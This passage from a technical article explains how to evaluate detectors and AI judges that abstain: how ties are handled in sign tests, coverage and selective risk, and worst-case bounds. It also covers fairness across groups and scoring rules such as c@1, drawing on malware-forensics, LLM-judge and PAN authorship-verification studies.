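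For the same reason, we should expect fewer than 84% of Euston's verdicts on single statements to be right. On the balanced test, 63.75% were. Real collections of statements are also rarely half false, as the balanced test was. If 5% of the statements were false and Euston's error rates stayed the same, only about 7.5% of its "false" verdicts would be correct.

### Fourteen pairs of memory snapshots

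The treatment of ties affects small tests more. Chudasama and colleagues had 14 complete pairs, each from a different malware family. Their detector turns a memory snapshot into a graph whose nodes are processes, code files and network connections, and a neural network gives the graph a probability of infection. The network gave the infected snapshot the higher probability in nine pairs and the lower in one. The two probabilities were exactly equal in the other four.

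A sign test asks how easily chance could produce such a result. If the detector were as likely to pick either member, the number of right picks among n decided pairs would follow the same distribution as heads in n coin tosses. With ties dropped, the p-value is the chance of at least 9 heads in 10 tosses:

(10 + 1) / 2¹⁰ = 0.011

If each tie counts as a loss, the p-value is the chance of at least 9 heads in 14 tosses of a fair coin, which is 3,473/16,384, or 0.212. Only the first result would normally count as significant.

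Chudasama and colleagues argue for counting these ties as losses because the network's raw outputs were so extreme that both members of a pair could round to the same probability. Dropping such a tie would treat it as a cautious abstention and reward the network for being overconfident.

They also tested a simpler method, logistic regression on features from the forensic rules. It had the same overall score as the network but decided every pair.

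| | Network, any gap | Network, gap of at least 0.05 | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, wrong, undecided | 9, 1, 4 | 4, 0, 10 | 11, 3, 0 |
| Decisive-pair coverage | 71.4% | 28.6% | 100% |
| Decisive accuracy | 90% | 100% | 78.6% |
| Overall score | 78.6% | 64.3% | 78.6% |
| p-value, ties dropped | 0.011 | 0.0625 | 0.029 |
| p-value, ties as losses | 0.212 | 0.971 | 0.029 |

The middle column shows a perfect decisive accuracy based on very little evidence. With a margin of 0.05, the network decided only four pairs and picked correctly in all of them, which gives an exact confidence interval of 40% to 100%. It abstained on five of the nine pairs it had originally picked correctly, because their gaps were smaller than the margin.

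Even these results favour the network, because it had seen all 14 pairs during training. Chudasama and colleagues retrained the logistic regression leaving out each pair in turn, but scored one fixed version of the network. The network's figures therefore show how well it could order familiar pairs, but not how well it would handle malware families it had not seen.

An auditor can sometimes recover the number of ties from a paper that reports only an average. The study gives the network's result as 0.786 ± 0.311, where each pair scores 1, ½ or 0. With F pairs, mean M and standard deviation σ:

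ties = 4F × (M − M² − σ²)

right picks = F × M − ties/2

Here the first formula gives 56 × (0.786 − 0.618 − 0.097), or about 4 ties, and the second gives 9 right picks. Logistic regression had the same mean but a standard deviation of 0.410, which gives no ties and 11 right picks. The method needs a standard deviation calculated by dividing by F, not F − 1. If the number of ties is not close to a whole number, the paper probably divided by F − 1.

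Some studies use a shuffle test instead of a sign test, reassigning the labels at random many times and counting how often the detector does as well as it did with the real labels. On matched pairs, each shuffle should only swap the two labels within a pair. Chudasama and colleagues found that their own shuffle had mixed labels across pairs, so a pair could end up with two infected members. They recommend reporting the sign test instead.

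Fourteen pairs are too few for most purposes. If every pair is decisive, a detector must be right on 11 of them to reach p < 0.05. A detector that is right on 75% of pairs in the long run would pass this test only 52% of the time. Chudasama and colleagues calculate that this detector needs 28 pairs for an 80% chance of passing, and that one right on 70% of pairs needs 42. Ties raise these numbers. If the test will drop undecided pairs, the evaluator should divide the required number by the expected coverage. At Euston's 41% coverage, getting 28 decisive pairs takes about 69 pairs.

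### When to discard ties

*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, the study of human preferences mentioned at the start, discards ties. There is a good case for this if the only question is which of two options people prefer, because a tie favours neither. If people have no preference overall, the remaining votes should split evenly however many ties there were, so the sign test keeps its stated false positive rate. Counting ties as losses for one side would make the result depend on which option the evaluator called the challenger.

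A tie can be the correct answer to a question about preference, since two replies may be equally good. But in a matched pair, one member has the target property and the other does not, so an undecided pair always means that the detector missed a real difference. An evaluation that discards ties can still show that the detector's picks are better than chance, but it can't measure how often the detector makes a pick.

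Counting every tie as a loss also has a problem, because it tests whether the detector picks the right member in more than half of all pairs. Euston picked the right member in 69 of 200 pairs, so it fails this test badly. But it picked the wrong member in only 13, and a split of 69 to 13 would occur by chance less than once in a million tests. Euston's picks contain real information, but it makes too few of them to sort most pairs.

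An evaluator should therefore report both p-values with the three counts, and explain why the ties arose. If the ties came from rounding or from a bias towards one verdict, the p-value computed without them should not be the main result.

### Language models as pairwise judges

Many developers use language models to compare two texts directly. The reference answers usually come from people, who sometimes judge the two texts tied. Developers can leave out pairs without a human preference, since these have no right answer, but they should count every pair where people preferred one text, even if the model gives no verdict.

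Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) follow this rule when they measure accuracy in *JudgeProfile*. They collected 50,013 pairs of replies and split them into training and test sets, leaving out the 3,092 pairs with tied reference labels. They counted a model's unreadable verdict on a test pair as an error.

Their main finding, about agreement between models, depends much more on abstention. They asked 21 language models which reply was better overall and, separately, which had more of each of 87 attributes, such as clarity or detail. They asked each attribute question with the replies in both orders and kept an answer only if the model chose the same reply both times. Two small models picked the second reply about 80% of the time and gave usable answers to only 17% and 11% of the attribute questions. The other 19 gave usable answers to between 27% and 64%.

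To compare two models, Cao and colleagues used only the questions that both had answered consistently. Joint coverage is the share of questions that meet this condition:

joint coverage = questions that both models decided / (87 × number of pairs)

The table gives averages over all pairings of the 19 models.

| | Agreement, both orders required | Joint coverage | Agreement, first order only | Joint coverage |
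|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models chose the same reply overall | 91.9% | 30.4% | 78.5% | 52.9% |
| Models chose different replies overall | 85.9% | 22.0% | 69.5% | 48.0% |

Cao and colleagues conclude that models often agree about attributes even when they disagree about which reply is better. The 85.9% agreement supports this only for the questions that both models decided, which are 22% of the total. Two models demonstrably agreed on about 19% of all questions and disagreed on 3%, and at least one model gave no consistent answer to the other 78%. An appendix repeats the analysis with "no consistent answer" as a third possible response. Agreement beyond chance is then lower for attributes (0.425) than for overall preferences (0.491), the reverse of the main result. The comparison is still imperfect because the models gave their overall preferences in only one order.

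Requiring the same choice in both orders is still good practice. *DecisionPivot* found that changing the order of the answer options altered 4.9% of one model's answers but lowered its accuracy by only half a point, because most of the changes cancelled out. An evaluator who ran the test in only one order would not have known which answers were unstable.

Pairs can also disappear before any judge sees them. *3DCodeBench* (Gao, Shu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 models that write code to produce 3D objects. Visitors to a website saw two objects side by side and voted for one of them, for a tie, or for "both bad". A vote for a tie or "both bad" counted as half a win for each model. The website showed only objects whose code had run successfully.

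That condition favours models whose code often fails. Gemini 3.5 Flash was rated 1,119 and Claude Opus 4.7 was rated 1,006, so Gemini should get about 66% of the points when both produce an object. But Gemini's code ran in only 46% of cases, compared with 91% for Claude's. If a failure counts as a loss, two failures count as a tie, and the models fail independently, Gemini's expected share falls to about 34% and the order reverses. Gao and colleagues do publish these rates. They also found that showing the models their error messages and letting them try again raised the rates to 95% for Gemini and 100% for Claude, so the reversal applies only to users who don't retry.

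### Comparing two detectors

Decisive accuracies from two detectors are computed on different pairs unless both detectors decided the same ones. The same is true of ratings. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, one judge gave 208 ratings and another 202, out of a possible 225, so the number of cases that both rated could be anywhere from 185 to 202.

An evaluator can solve this by recording both detectors' results for every pair. Detectors A and B in the earlier example decided 40 and 180 of the same 200 pairs, with accuracies of 95% and 85%. Their full results might look like this:

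| | B right | B wrong | B undecided | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A right | 34 | 2 | 2 | 38 |
| A wrong | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| A undecided | 117 | 25 | 18 | 160 |
| Total | 153 | 27 | 20 | 200 |

On the 38 pairs that both detectors decided, each was right 36 times, so A has no advantage there. B's lower overall accuracy comes from the 142 pairs that it decided and A did not, where it was right 82% of the time. The same totals could also come from results in which A was more accurate on the shared pairs, so readers need more than the totals to compare the two detectors.

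## Testing whether abstentions hide the hard cases

In the example of 200 matched pairs, detector A left 160 undecided. That caution was sound if its picks on those pairs would have been little better than guesses. But if it could have picked correctly in most of them, or if they were simply the difficult ones, its 95% decisive accuracy describes only the easy part of the test. Its coverage is 20% in all these cases, even if an operator deliberately tuned it to avoid difficult pairs.

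An auditor can calculate how much the totals leave open. Suppose someone forced A to pick a member in every pair. At worst, all the new picks would be wrong, and at best they would all be right. With R right picks, U undecided pairs and N pairs in total:

lowest possible accuracy = R / N

highest possible accuracy = (R + U) / N

| | Right | Wrong | Undecided | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
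| Detector A | 38 | 2 | 160 | 19% | 99% |
| Detector B | 153 | 27 | 20 | 76.5% | 86.5% |
| Euston | 69 | 13 | 118 | 34.5% | 93.5% |

The distance between the bounds is always one minus coverage. A could therefore be much worse than B or clearly better. A would need to be right on 115 of its 160 undecided pairs, or 72%, just to reach B's lower bound. The midpoint of each range is the overall score from the previous section. An evaluator needs more evidence to narrow the range, and can get it in six ways.

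### Coverage by class, difficulty and group

The easiest test compares coverage for harmless items and targets, using results the evaluator already has. In the earlier example of 1,000 items, coverage was 75% overall, but 78% for harmless items and only 50% for targets. The 50% matters most to a buyer who wants to catch targets.

A breakdown by difficulty needs a measure of difficulty that doesn't come from the detector. If an evaluator calls an item hard because the detector had low confidence in it, the abstentions will fall on hard items by definition. *FINEXAM-10K* (Lin, Sun and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem with a panel of 17 language models, which answered 10,198 multiple-choice questions modelled on the professional exams for investment analysts and financial risk managers. A question counts as easy if at least two-thirds of the panel answered it correctly, hard if at most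 one-third did, and medium otherwise. Models run locally and models reached through an online service get equal weight. To report one model's results by difficulty, the paper recalculates the bands without that model.

Exam level would have been a poor substitute for the panel's difficulty bands. It was only weakly associated with them, and all 17 models scored lower on the second level of the analysts' exam than on the third.

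Some hard items are undecidable, so low coverage of hard items doesn't prove that a detector is avoiding difficult decisions. Of the 1,437 hard questions, 1,065 had lost a table, image or shared passage needed to answer them. The best model accuracy was 34.7% on all the hard questions and 54.6% on the 372 complete ones. An evaluator should separate undecidable items from hard but decidable ones before judging a detector's abstentions.

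Coverage can also differ between groups of people. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) studied this on five image and text datasets in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*. Abstaining on low-confidence items raised average accuracy but often widened the gap between groups, and for some groups accuracy fell as the model abstained more. This happens when a model relies on a cue that misleads it for one group. The model makes those mistakes with high confidence, so a stricter threshold does not filter them out.

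Suppose an essay detector treats simple vocabulary as a sign of machine writing, and 200 of 1,000 essays are by students writing in a second language.

| | First-language essays | Second-language essays | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essays | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Accuracy if forced to decide all | 90% | 45% | 81% |
| Essays decided | 640 | 60 | 700 |
| Coverage | 80% | 30% | 70% |
| Right verdicts | 621 | 21 | 642 |
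| Accuracy on decided essays | 97% | 35% | 91.7% |

Abstention raises overall accuracy by almost 11 points, but second-language students who get a verdict are worse off than before. Coverage alone would not have revealed this, because frequent abstention on their work can look like suitable caution. The evaluator therefore needs both coverage and selective risk for each group.

Jones and colleagues found that abstention helped every group when they first trained the model to be about equally accurate across groups. Yin, Ton and colleagues (2023), in *Fair Classifiers that Abstain without Harm*, left the classifier unchanged and chose its abstentions to meet a fairness target without lowering any group's accuracy. The classifier can then abstain much more often for one group than for another. The group with more abstentions waits longer for decisions under referral and is blocked more often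 under fail-closed.

### Comparing with random abstention

A detector that abstains at random is, on average, as accurate on the items it decides as on the whole set. If a detector is more accurate on the items it decides, it is abstaining on items where it would more often be wrong. To make this comparison, the evaluator needs a verdict for every item, including the verdicts the detector would have given where it abstained.

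Lin and colleagues tested a language model on 1,199 of their exam questions, 599 of which lacked information needed to answer them. An automated check predicted whether each question was answerable, and the system withheld the model's answer if the check predicted that the question was unanswerable.

| | Questions answered | Accuracy on those |
|---|---|---|
| No abstention | 1,199 | 57.55% |
| Random abstention (average) | 284 | 57.56% |
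| Answerability check | 284 | 85.92% |

None of 4,000 random simulations reached 85.92%. An evaluator can also do without simulations. If the full set has N items and accuracy a, the accuracy of n items chosen at random has a standard deviation of

√( a(1 − a)/n × (N − n)/(N − 1) )

which is 2.6 percentage points here. The gain of 28 points is about eleven times as large, so the check clearly identified questions on which the model was likely to fail.

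But a detector that skips every difficult case would also easily beat random abstention. The test can show that abstentions aren't arbitrary, but not whether there are too many. This detector abstained too much, withholding 320 of the 600 answerable questions, or 53.3%. The published rates also imply that the model got 690 answers right and released 244 of them, so 446 of the 915 withheld answers, or 49%, were right. Guessing would have been right 25% to 33% of the time, since the questions have three or four options.

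The 23.7% coverage also depends on the mix of questions. Lin and colleagues chose a sample in which about half the questions were answerable, compared with about three-quarters of the full collection. If the check behaved the same way on the full collection, coverage would be about 35%, and about 40% of all questions would be answerable ones that it withheld. These figures are rough because the researchers also selected the sample by difficulty.

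### Comparing detectors at equal coverage

When two detectors have different coverage, any single score partly reflects how often each one abstains. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, give an example with two language models:

| | Low-coverage model | High-coverage model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 5% | 80% |
| Answers that are right | 99% | 90% |
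| Right answers, as a share of all questions | 4.95% | 72% |
| Wrong answers, as a share of all questions | 0.05% | 8% |

The low-coverage model gives fewer wrong answers and the high-coverage model gives more right ones, but neither result shows which is better at choosing what to withhold. The high-coverage model might also be 99% right on the 5% of questions it is most confident about. To find out, an evaluator can raise the high-coverage model's threshold until both models answer the same share of questions, then compare their selective risk. For detectors A and B, the evaluator would keep B's 40 most confident pairs and check whether B picked correctly in more than 38 of them.

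A lower risk at equal coverage can still have two causes: the detector may give better verdicts, or it may be better at withholding bad ones. Zhang and colleagues separate the two with an exact formula for a system built from an existing model:

risk = r₀/c − G − D × (1 − c)/c

Here c is coverage and r₀ is the original model's error rate when it answers everything. G is the number of errors the new system corrected minus the number it introduced, all divided by the number of items it decided. D is the share of withheld items that the original model got wrong.

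Suppose the original detector gets 400 of 1,000 items wrong. Its developers retrain it, and it now decides 700 items and withholds 300. The original got 240 of those 300 wrong, so D is 80%. Among the 700 decided items, retraining corrected 35 more errors than it introduced, so G is 5%. That leaves 400 − 240 − 35 = 125 errors in 700 verdicts, a risk of 17.9%. Without the corrections, the risk would have been 22.9%. An auditor who saw only the fall from 40% to 17.9% might credit all of it to abstention.

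Zhang and colleagues applied the formula to TruthRL, a method that trains a language model with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. They compared it with the original model plus a confidence threshold set to give the same coverage. Averaged over three models and three collections of factual questions, the original model had been wrong on 84.3% of the questions that TruthRL declined to answer. The figure was only 59.5% for a threshold on the average log-probability of the words in an answer, and 84.6% for a threshold on semantic entropy, which measures how much the meanings of several sampled answers vary.

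TruthRL was therefore no better than a good threshold at choosing which answers to withhold. Its average risk was still lower (26.9%, against 31.3% for the semantic-entropy threshold) because its training had also made its answers more accurate.

The researchers then trained the same models for accuracy alone and added a threshold on a confidence score computed from the model's internal activations. This method had lower risk than TruthRL in 17 of 27 comparisons at equal coverage, by 1.5 points on average. The advantage came entirely from Qwen3-8B, where it was about 5 points. TruthRL was slightly ahead on the other two models. The results suggest that the simpler method performs about as well as TruthRL, but they don't show that it is generally better.

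Equal coverage is hard to arrange for some systems. Zhang and colleagues trained TruthRL with three different rewards for abstaining, and in eight of nine settings its coverage varied by less than five points. An evaluator can lower such a system's coverage by adding a threshold but cannot recover verdicts it never gave, so the two systems have to be compared at the lower of their coverages. The evaluator should also match coverage within each class. Otherwise, one detector might decide mostly harmless items and the other mostly targets.

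### Forcing a verdict

The most direct way to learn what abstentions hide is to make the detector decide those cases. If the detector produces a score, the evaluator can ignore the abstention threshold and take the more likely class. If it is a language model, the evaluator can ask again in a way that makes abstaining harder. Forced verdicts that are no more accurate than guesses suggest that the abstentions were justified, but if they are much more accurate, the detector had useful evidence that the abstentions left out.

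*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* comes close to this test. The judge, GPT-5, scored each response from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values, so its scores tied on 59.8% of 7,000 pairs. When it was given both responses together and asked which was better, it called only 3.9% of pairs a tie.

Its accuracy on the 3,662 pairs that separate scoring had tied was 78.5% overall. Accuracy ranged from 66.3% where one response was only slightly better by the reference standard to 94.1% where it was much better. Separate scoring had therefore produced ties even where the difference was large.

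This was not strictly a forced verdict, because the new prompt still allowed a tie and the judge left 2.1% of the pairs undecided. The prompt also changed the task by showing the judge both responses together. The judge could tell them apart that way, but the two identical scores contained nothing that could have broken the tie. A detector that examines one essay at a time has no other essay to compare it with, so it would need finer scores instead.

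Breaking ties also raises coverage even if the method has nothing to do with the target. The study adjusted the scores for response length, which broke many ties. The judge's choices among four responses improved slightly, closing another 2.6% of the gap between random and perfect selection, but its scores agreed less often with the reference standard about which of two responses was better. Evaluators should therefore report the accuracy of forced verdicts separately from that of the original verdicts.

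High forced accuracy also doesn't mean that the detector should always decide. With the accusation penalties used earlier, flagging an essay is better than referring it only if the detector is at least 95% confident. Direct comparison can also take too many resources. When the study gave judges a fixed budget for choosing among four responses, comparing every pair did worse than scoring each response separately.

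Forcing a decision on even a sample of the undecided cases narrows the worst-case bounds considerably. Suppose an evaluator draws 40 of detector A's 160 undecided pairs at random, forces a pick in each, and finds that 24 (60%) are right, with a 95% confidence interval of 43% to 75%. Applying that interval to all 160 pairs gives a range of about 54% to 79% for A's full accuracy, compared with 19% to 99% from the totals alone.

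### Switching off the abstention rules

Some detectors abstain in two stages. They first abstain if an item's score falls in a middle band, then apply further rules, called gates, that can turn a verdict into an abstention. A high abstention rate may reflect a cautious policy or scores that do not separate the classes. Rerunning the same items with the gates off shows which it is.

| Result with the gates off | Likely explanation |
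|---|---|
| Coverage rises, and the new verdicts are about as accurate as the others | The gates are too strict |
| Coverage rises, and the new verdicts are little better than guesses | The gates are doing their job |
| Coverage hardly changes | The scores themselves fall in the middle band |

The malware detector that Chudasama and colleagues tested on memory snapshots is an example of the last result. It combines three signals into a score from 0 to 1, calls a snapshot benign below 0.40 and malicious at 0.65 or above, and sends anything in between to an analyst. Four checks can also send a snapshot to an analyst, for example when repeated runs of the neural network give different probabilities.

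With all the gates switched off, 41 of the 43 snapshots still went to an analyst, compared with 42 before. Those 41 had scores in the middle band, and the other two received the label "anomalous unknown", which is also an abstention. Loosening the gates therefore could not have produced a verdict on any of the snapshots.

The cause was that the two models behind the score had learned nearly the same thing. One measured how closely a snapshot resembled infected machines, and the other measured how closely it resembled clean ones. Their outputs should have moved in opposite directions, but they rose and fell together, and for 30 of the 43 snapshots they differed by less than 0.05. The models had learned so little difference because the supposedly clean snapshots used for training showed many of the same warning signs as the infected ones.

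A narrower middle band would not have helped much either. One of the three signals, a classifier with its own thresholds, gave a verdict on 41 snapshots when used alone, but only 22 of those verdicts (53.7%) agreed with the labels. The labels are doubtful too, so this figure does not measure the classifier's true accuracy, but it is no reason to trust the extra verdicts.

The order in which an evaluator switches off the gates matters because one snapshot can trigger several of them. In this system, 28 of the 42 snapshots triggered both the gate for unstable probabilities and the gate for similar model outputs. Only one snapshot triggered the similar-outputs gate alone, so an evaluator who switched off just that gate would have concluded that it hardly mattered. It is better to switch off all the gates first and then restore them one at a time.

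### Including cases where abstaining is right

Every matched pair has a right answer, so a detector can never earn credit for abstaining on a test made only of pairs. The evaluator also needs items that nobody could decide, such as an essay cut to one sentence, a theorem without one of its assumptions, or a factual claim without its evidence. The evaluator should then report the abstention rate on undecidable items alongside the coverage of decidable ones.

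| System | Abstention on undecidable items | Coverage of decidable items |
|---|---|---|
| Always abstains | 100% | 0% |
| Never abstains | 0% | 100% |
| Abstains at random on 76.3% of items | 76.3% | 23.7% |
| Answerability check of Lin and colleagues | 99.3% | 46.7% |

The answerability check abstained on 595 of the 599 unanswerable questions but decided fewer than half of the answerable ones. Both rates are much better than random abstention would give. *CliniCARE-Bench* uses the complements of these rates: over-commitment, the share of unanswerable questions decided, and over-abstention, the share of answerable questions left undecided.

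*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test of this kind for language models. Its 20 datasets contain more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, as well as answerable ones. Some of the unanswerable questions have no known answer, some rest on a false assumption, and some omit necessary information. For example, a question might ask for a dog's dose at 5 mg per kilogram without giving the dog's weight.

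For mathematics and science, the researchers copied answerable questions and deleted everything before the final question. This produces a different kind of matched pair, in which the model should answer the original and abstain on the copy. A model that abstains because a topic is difficult will treat both versions alike, while one that detects the missing information will treat them differently.

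Kirichenko and colleagues measured abstention recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained, and abstention precision, the share of its abstentions that were correct. Precision was generally high, so these models seldom abstained on answerable questions. Recall varied greatly and was almost zero on one set of medical questions. Within the Llama family, larger models were hardly better than smaller ones.

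Training models to reason step by step made them worse at abstaining. Two such models abstained 24% less, on average, than the versions without this training. Letting the models reason for longer generally improved their accuracy on answerable questions but made them even worse at abstaining. They often invented the missing information, and sometimes gave a definite answer after expressing uncertainty in their written reasoning. A model can therefore notice a gap in the evidence without abstaining, so an evaluator who can read the reasoning should record both whether the model noticed the gap and whether it abstained.

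All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so these results are weak evidence of how often current models abstain. The measurements also contain some error, because another language model labeled the abstentions, and it agreed with human reviewers on 88% of a sample. The method is still useful for detectors, because a test with only answerable questions would have made longer reasoning look like a pure improvement.

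The evaluator also has to check that items treated as undecidable really are. Lin and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1 answered 79.75% of all 10,198 exam questions correctly, and 90.64% of the 7,625 that were complete. It therefore answered about 47% of the incomplete ones correctly, well above the rate for guessing. The remaining text may contain clues, or the model may have seen the questions during training. Abstaining on an incomplete question is reasonable, but a test that scores only accuracy would give it no credit.

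### A shortcut that no coverage test reveals

These tests compare a detector's abstentions with its mistakes, as measured by the labels, so they cannot show when the labels follow some difference between the classes other than the target. Chudasama and colleagues demonstrate this with CIC-MalMem-2022, a public dataset on which other researchers have reported close to 100% accuracy in detecting malware. It contains 58,596 records of computer memory, half labelled benign and half malicious. The records hold counts of running programs, services and similar features instead of full memory images, so the researchers replaced their neural network with the averaged outputs of two standard models.

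This detector gave a verdict on 99.9% of the records and was wrong on 0.11% of those. It did equally well on malware families absent from its training data. With the gates on, only 0.16% of the records went to an analyst. With so few abstentions, breakdowns by class, forced verdicts and worst-case bounds would have given almost no reason to question the results.

But one count with no direct connection to malware, the average number of DLLs (Windows shared code libraries) loaded per running program, separated the classes almost as well. A rule that called a record benign if this average was above 42.6 was right on 98.7% of the dataset. The number of background services separated them nearly as well. It was exactly 395 or 392 in 98% of the benign records and exactly 389 in 93% of the malicious ones.

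Most likely, the benign records came from busier machines or machines set up differently, and the detector learned to tell the machines apart. Signs of infection were often more common in the benign records than in the malicious ones. Every benign record contained at least one memory region that a standard forensic tool flags as possible injected code. When Chudasama and colleagues compared benign records with malicious ones, the benign record had more of these regions in 72% of comparisons.

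Holding out whole malware families could not reveal the problem, because the benign records don't identify the machine they came from. The same machines may therefore appear in both the training and test data. A detector trained this way might confidently classify an infected but busy computer as clean instead of abstaining.

The evaluator can also train a rule on each feature separately and see whether any of these rules performs nearly as well as the full detector. This takes minutes and needs no new data. A stronger check is to collect clean and infected snapshots from the same machines, independently confirm that the clean ones are clean, and run the detector on those pairs.

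## Choosing a score that counts abstentions

An evaluator who has counted the right, wrong and undecided pairs often wants a single score to rank detectors. That score depends on how much credit the evaluator gives each undecided pair.

### Four ways to score an undecided pair

The table applies four common rules to detectors A and B and to Euston's published results.

| Rule for undecided pairs | Detector A | Detector B | Euston |
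|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 95% | 85% | 84.1% |
| Count each as half right | 59% | 81.5% | 64% |
| Count each as wrong | 19% | 76.5% | 34.5% |
| c@1 (partial credit, explained below) | 34.2% | 84.2% | 54.9% |

Only the first rule ranks A above B. It rewards a detector for deciding only when it is very confident, however rarely that is. Peñas and Rodrigo (2011), in *A Simple Measure to Assess Non-response*, point out that a system could cheat by answering one question it is sure of and leaving the rest blank.

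If each undecided pair counts as half right, a detector raises its expected score by picking a member whenever its chance of being right is above 50%. Peñas and Rodrigo show that this rule ranks systems in the same order as awarding 1 point for a right answer, 0 for none and −1 for a wrong one. They object that the rule gives every system the same credit for an unanswered question, however well the system did on the others. Replacing every abstention with a coin toss also leaves the expected score unchanged, so the score doesn't distinguish caution from guessing.

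Counting undecided pairs as wrong rewards guessing. If A decided each of its 160 undecided pairs by coin toss, its expected score would rise from 19% to 59%, even though the tosses carry no information about those pairs.

### c@1, and when it pays to abstain

Peñas and Rodrigo designed c@1, short for "correctness at one", for reading tests in which a wrong answer does more harm than a blank:

c@1 = (1/n) × (correct + unanswered × correct/n)

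Here n is the number of questions. Each unanswered question adds a fraction of a point equal to the share of all questions that the system answered correctly. B picked the right member in 153 of the 200 pairs (76.5%), so its 20 undecided pairs add 15.3 points, for a total of 168.3. A picked the right member in 38 pairs (19%), so its 160 undecided pairs add only 30.4 points, for a total of 68.4. A system that answers everything gets its ordinary accuracy, and one that answers nothing gets zero.

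c@1 can separate systems that have the same accuracy. In a 2009 contest with 500 questions, one Romanian system gave 237 right answers and 156 wrong ones, and left 107 questions blank. Another gave 236 right answers and 264 wrong ones. Both had an accuracy of 47%, but the first had a c@1 score of 58% and the second had 47%.

To see when abstaining pays, suppose a detector has R right picks among N pairs, and U pairs are undecided, including the one it is considering. If it abstains on that pair, its score is

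R × (N + U) / N²

If it picks a member and has a chance p of being right, its expected score is

(R + p) × (N + U − 1) / N²

Abstaining gives the higher score when

p < R / (N + U − 1)

B gains by abstaining on a pair when its chance of being right is below 153/219, or about 70%. The same limit is 38/359, or 11%, for A and 69/317, or 22%, for Euston. A random guess is right half of the time, so A and Euston would both score higher by guessing on every pair they left undecided. A would rise from 34.2% to an expected 59%, and Euston from 54.9% to 64%.

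So c@1 rewards abstaining in a detector that gets most pairs right and guessing in one that doesn't, even though weak detectors have more reason to abstain. The limit also doesn't depend on how much harm errors do. With the harm values used earlier for accusations, a detector should be 95% sure before it flags an essay, whatever its record on other essays.

An evaluator can inflate c@1 by adding easy items. Suppose a test has 800 easy pairs and 200 hard ones, and a detector gets every easy pair right and abstains on every hard one. Its c@1 is 0.8 × 1.2, or 96%, and 16 of those percentage points are credit for abstentions. On the hard pairs alone, it would score zero. Computing c@1 separately for each level of difficulty prevents correct answers on easy pairs from earning credit for abstentions on hard ones.

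Peñas and Rodrigo also tested c@1 on 44 sets of answers from the 2009 contest. When they drew random subsets of the questions, it ranked the systems about as consistently as accuracy did. This is evidence that c@1 is reliable, but it doesn't show that c@1 gives the right amount of credit for a blank answer.

### How the PAN contests score "undecided"

PAN is a long-running series of text forensics contests. In its authorship verification tasks, programs judge whether the same person wrote two texts. In 2013, PAN ranked entrants by accuracy multiplied by ROC-AUC, the probability that a program gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one. In 2014, it replaced accuracy with c@1, according to *Improving Authorship Verification using Linguistic Divergence* (2021). Entrants score each case from 0 to 1 and abstain by submitting exactly 0.5, according to *On the State of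 the Art in Authorship Attribution and Authorship Verification* (2022).

Entrants soon noticed that they could tune their scores to this rule. *Author Identification using Multi-headed Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015) observes that ROC-AUC depends only on the order of the scores. So an entrant can shift all the scores to suit c@1 without changing ROC-AUC, as long as few cases have to share the value 0.5. Entrants that year also knew that exactly half of the answers were "yes", which would help them place the midpoint, but users of a real detector rarely know how many of their items are targets.

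The 2024 contest, described in *Overview of the “Voight-Kampff” Generative AI Authorship Verification Task* (Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues, 2024), applied the same scoring to machine-written text. Like the matched pairs described earlier, its test paired news articles from 2021 with articles that language models wrote from summaries of them. A score below 0.5 meant that the left text was human, a score above 0.5 meant that the right one was, and exactly 0.5 meant no decision. The organisers ran 43 systems on 70 versions of the test and averaged five measures: ROC-AUC, c@1, F1, F0.5u and the complement of the Brier score.

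These measures give conflicting advice about a doubtful case:

| Measure | Effect of submitting exactly 0.5 | Best response to a doubtful case |
|---|---|---|
| ROC-AUC | Ties with every other case at 0.5 | A distinct score that preserves the order |
| Complement of the Brier score | Counts as a probability of one half | The honest probability |
| c@1 | Earns partial credit | 0.5, if the chance of being right is low enough |
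| F0.5u | Counts as a missed positive | A negative verdict, unless a positive is likely |

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the submitted probability and the truth, and PAN subtracts it from 1. An abstention, submitted as 0.5, always scores 0.75. An honest probability p scores 1 − p(1 − p) on average. This is 0.79 when p is 0.7 and never less than 0.75, so a detector can't raise its expected score by abstaining instead of submitting an honest probability.

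F0.5u combines precision (the share of positive verdicts that are right) with recall, and gives precision more weight. Counting non-answers as missed positives gives

F0.5u = 1.25 × TP / (1.25 × TP + 0.25 × (FN + U) + FP)

where TP is the number of correct positive verdicts, FP the number of false alarms, FN the number of misses and U the number of non-answers. A non-answer adds 0.25 to the denominator in every case. A negative verdict adds 0.25 only if the item is a target and nothing if it isn't. A program that wants a high F0.5u should therefore never abstain. It should call doubtful items negative, which for an AI-text detector means "human-written".

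One 2024 entry used a language model that answered "undecided" when neither "positive" nor "negative" was its most likely output. Its ROC-AUC of 0.901 was the fourth highest among all the systems, but its c@1 was only 0.733, and it finished fifteenth among the entrants. A system that ordered the pairs well but often declined to decide could produce these results, but so could a badly placed threshold.

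The contest also had failure abstentions. Three programs could not run on texts cut to 35 words because their code assumed a minimum length. The organisers gave each program the average score of the other systems on those texts. All the systems struggled with the short texts, so a program that crashed may have scored higher than it would have by running.

In 2025 PAN moved from pairs to single texts and kept the same measures. *Overview of the “Voight-Kampff” Generative AI Authorship Verification Task* (Bevendorff, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists one entry that flagged every human-written text, a false-positive rate of 100%, yet had a c@1 of 0.848. A program that flagged every text would get the same score, because most parts of the test consisted largely or entirely of machine-written text. The entry's overall score of 0.870 put it ahead of Binoculars, an established detector, which scored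 0.863 with a false-positive rate of 26%. The organisers published the false-positive rates but did not use them in the ranking.

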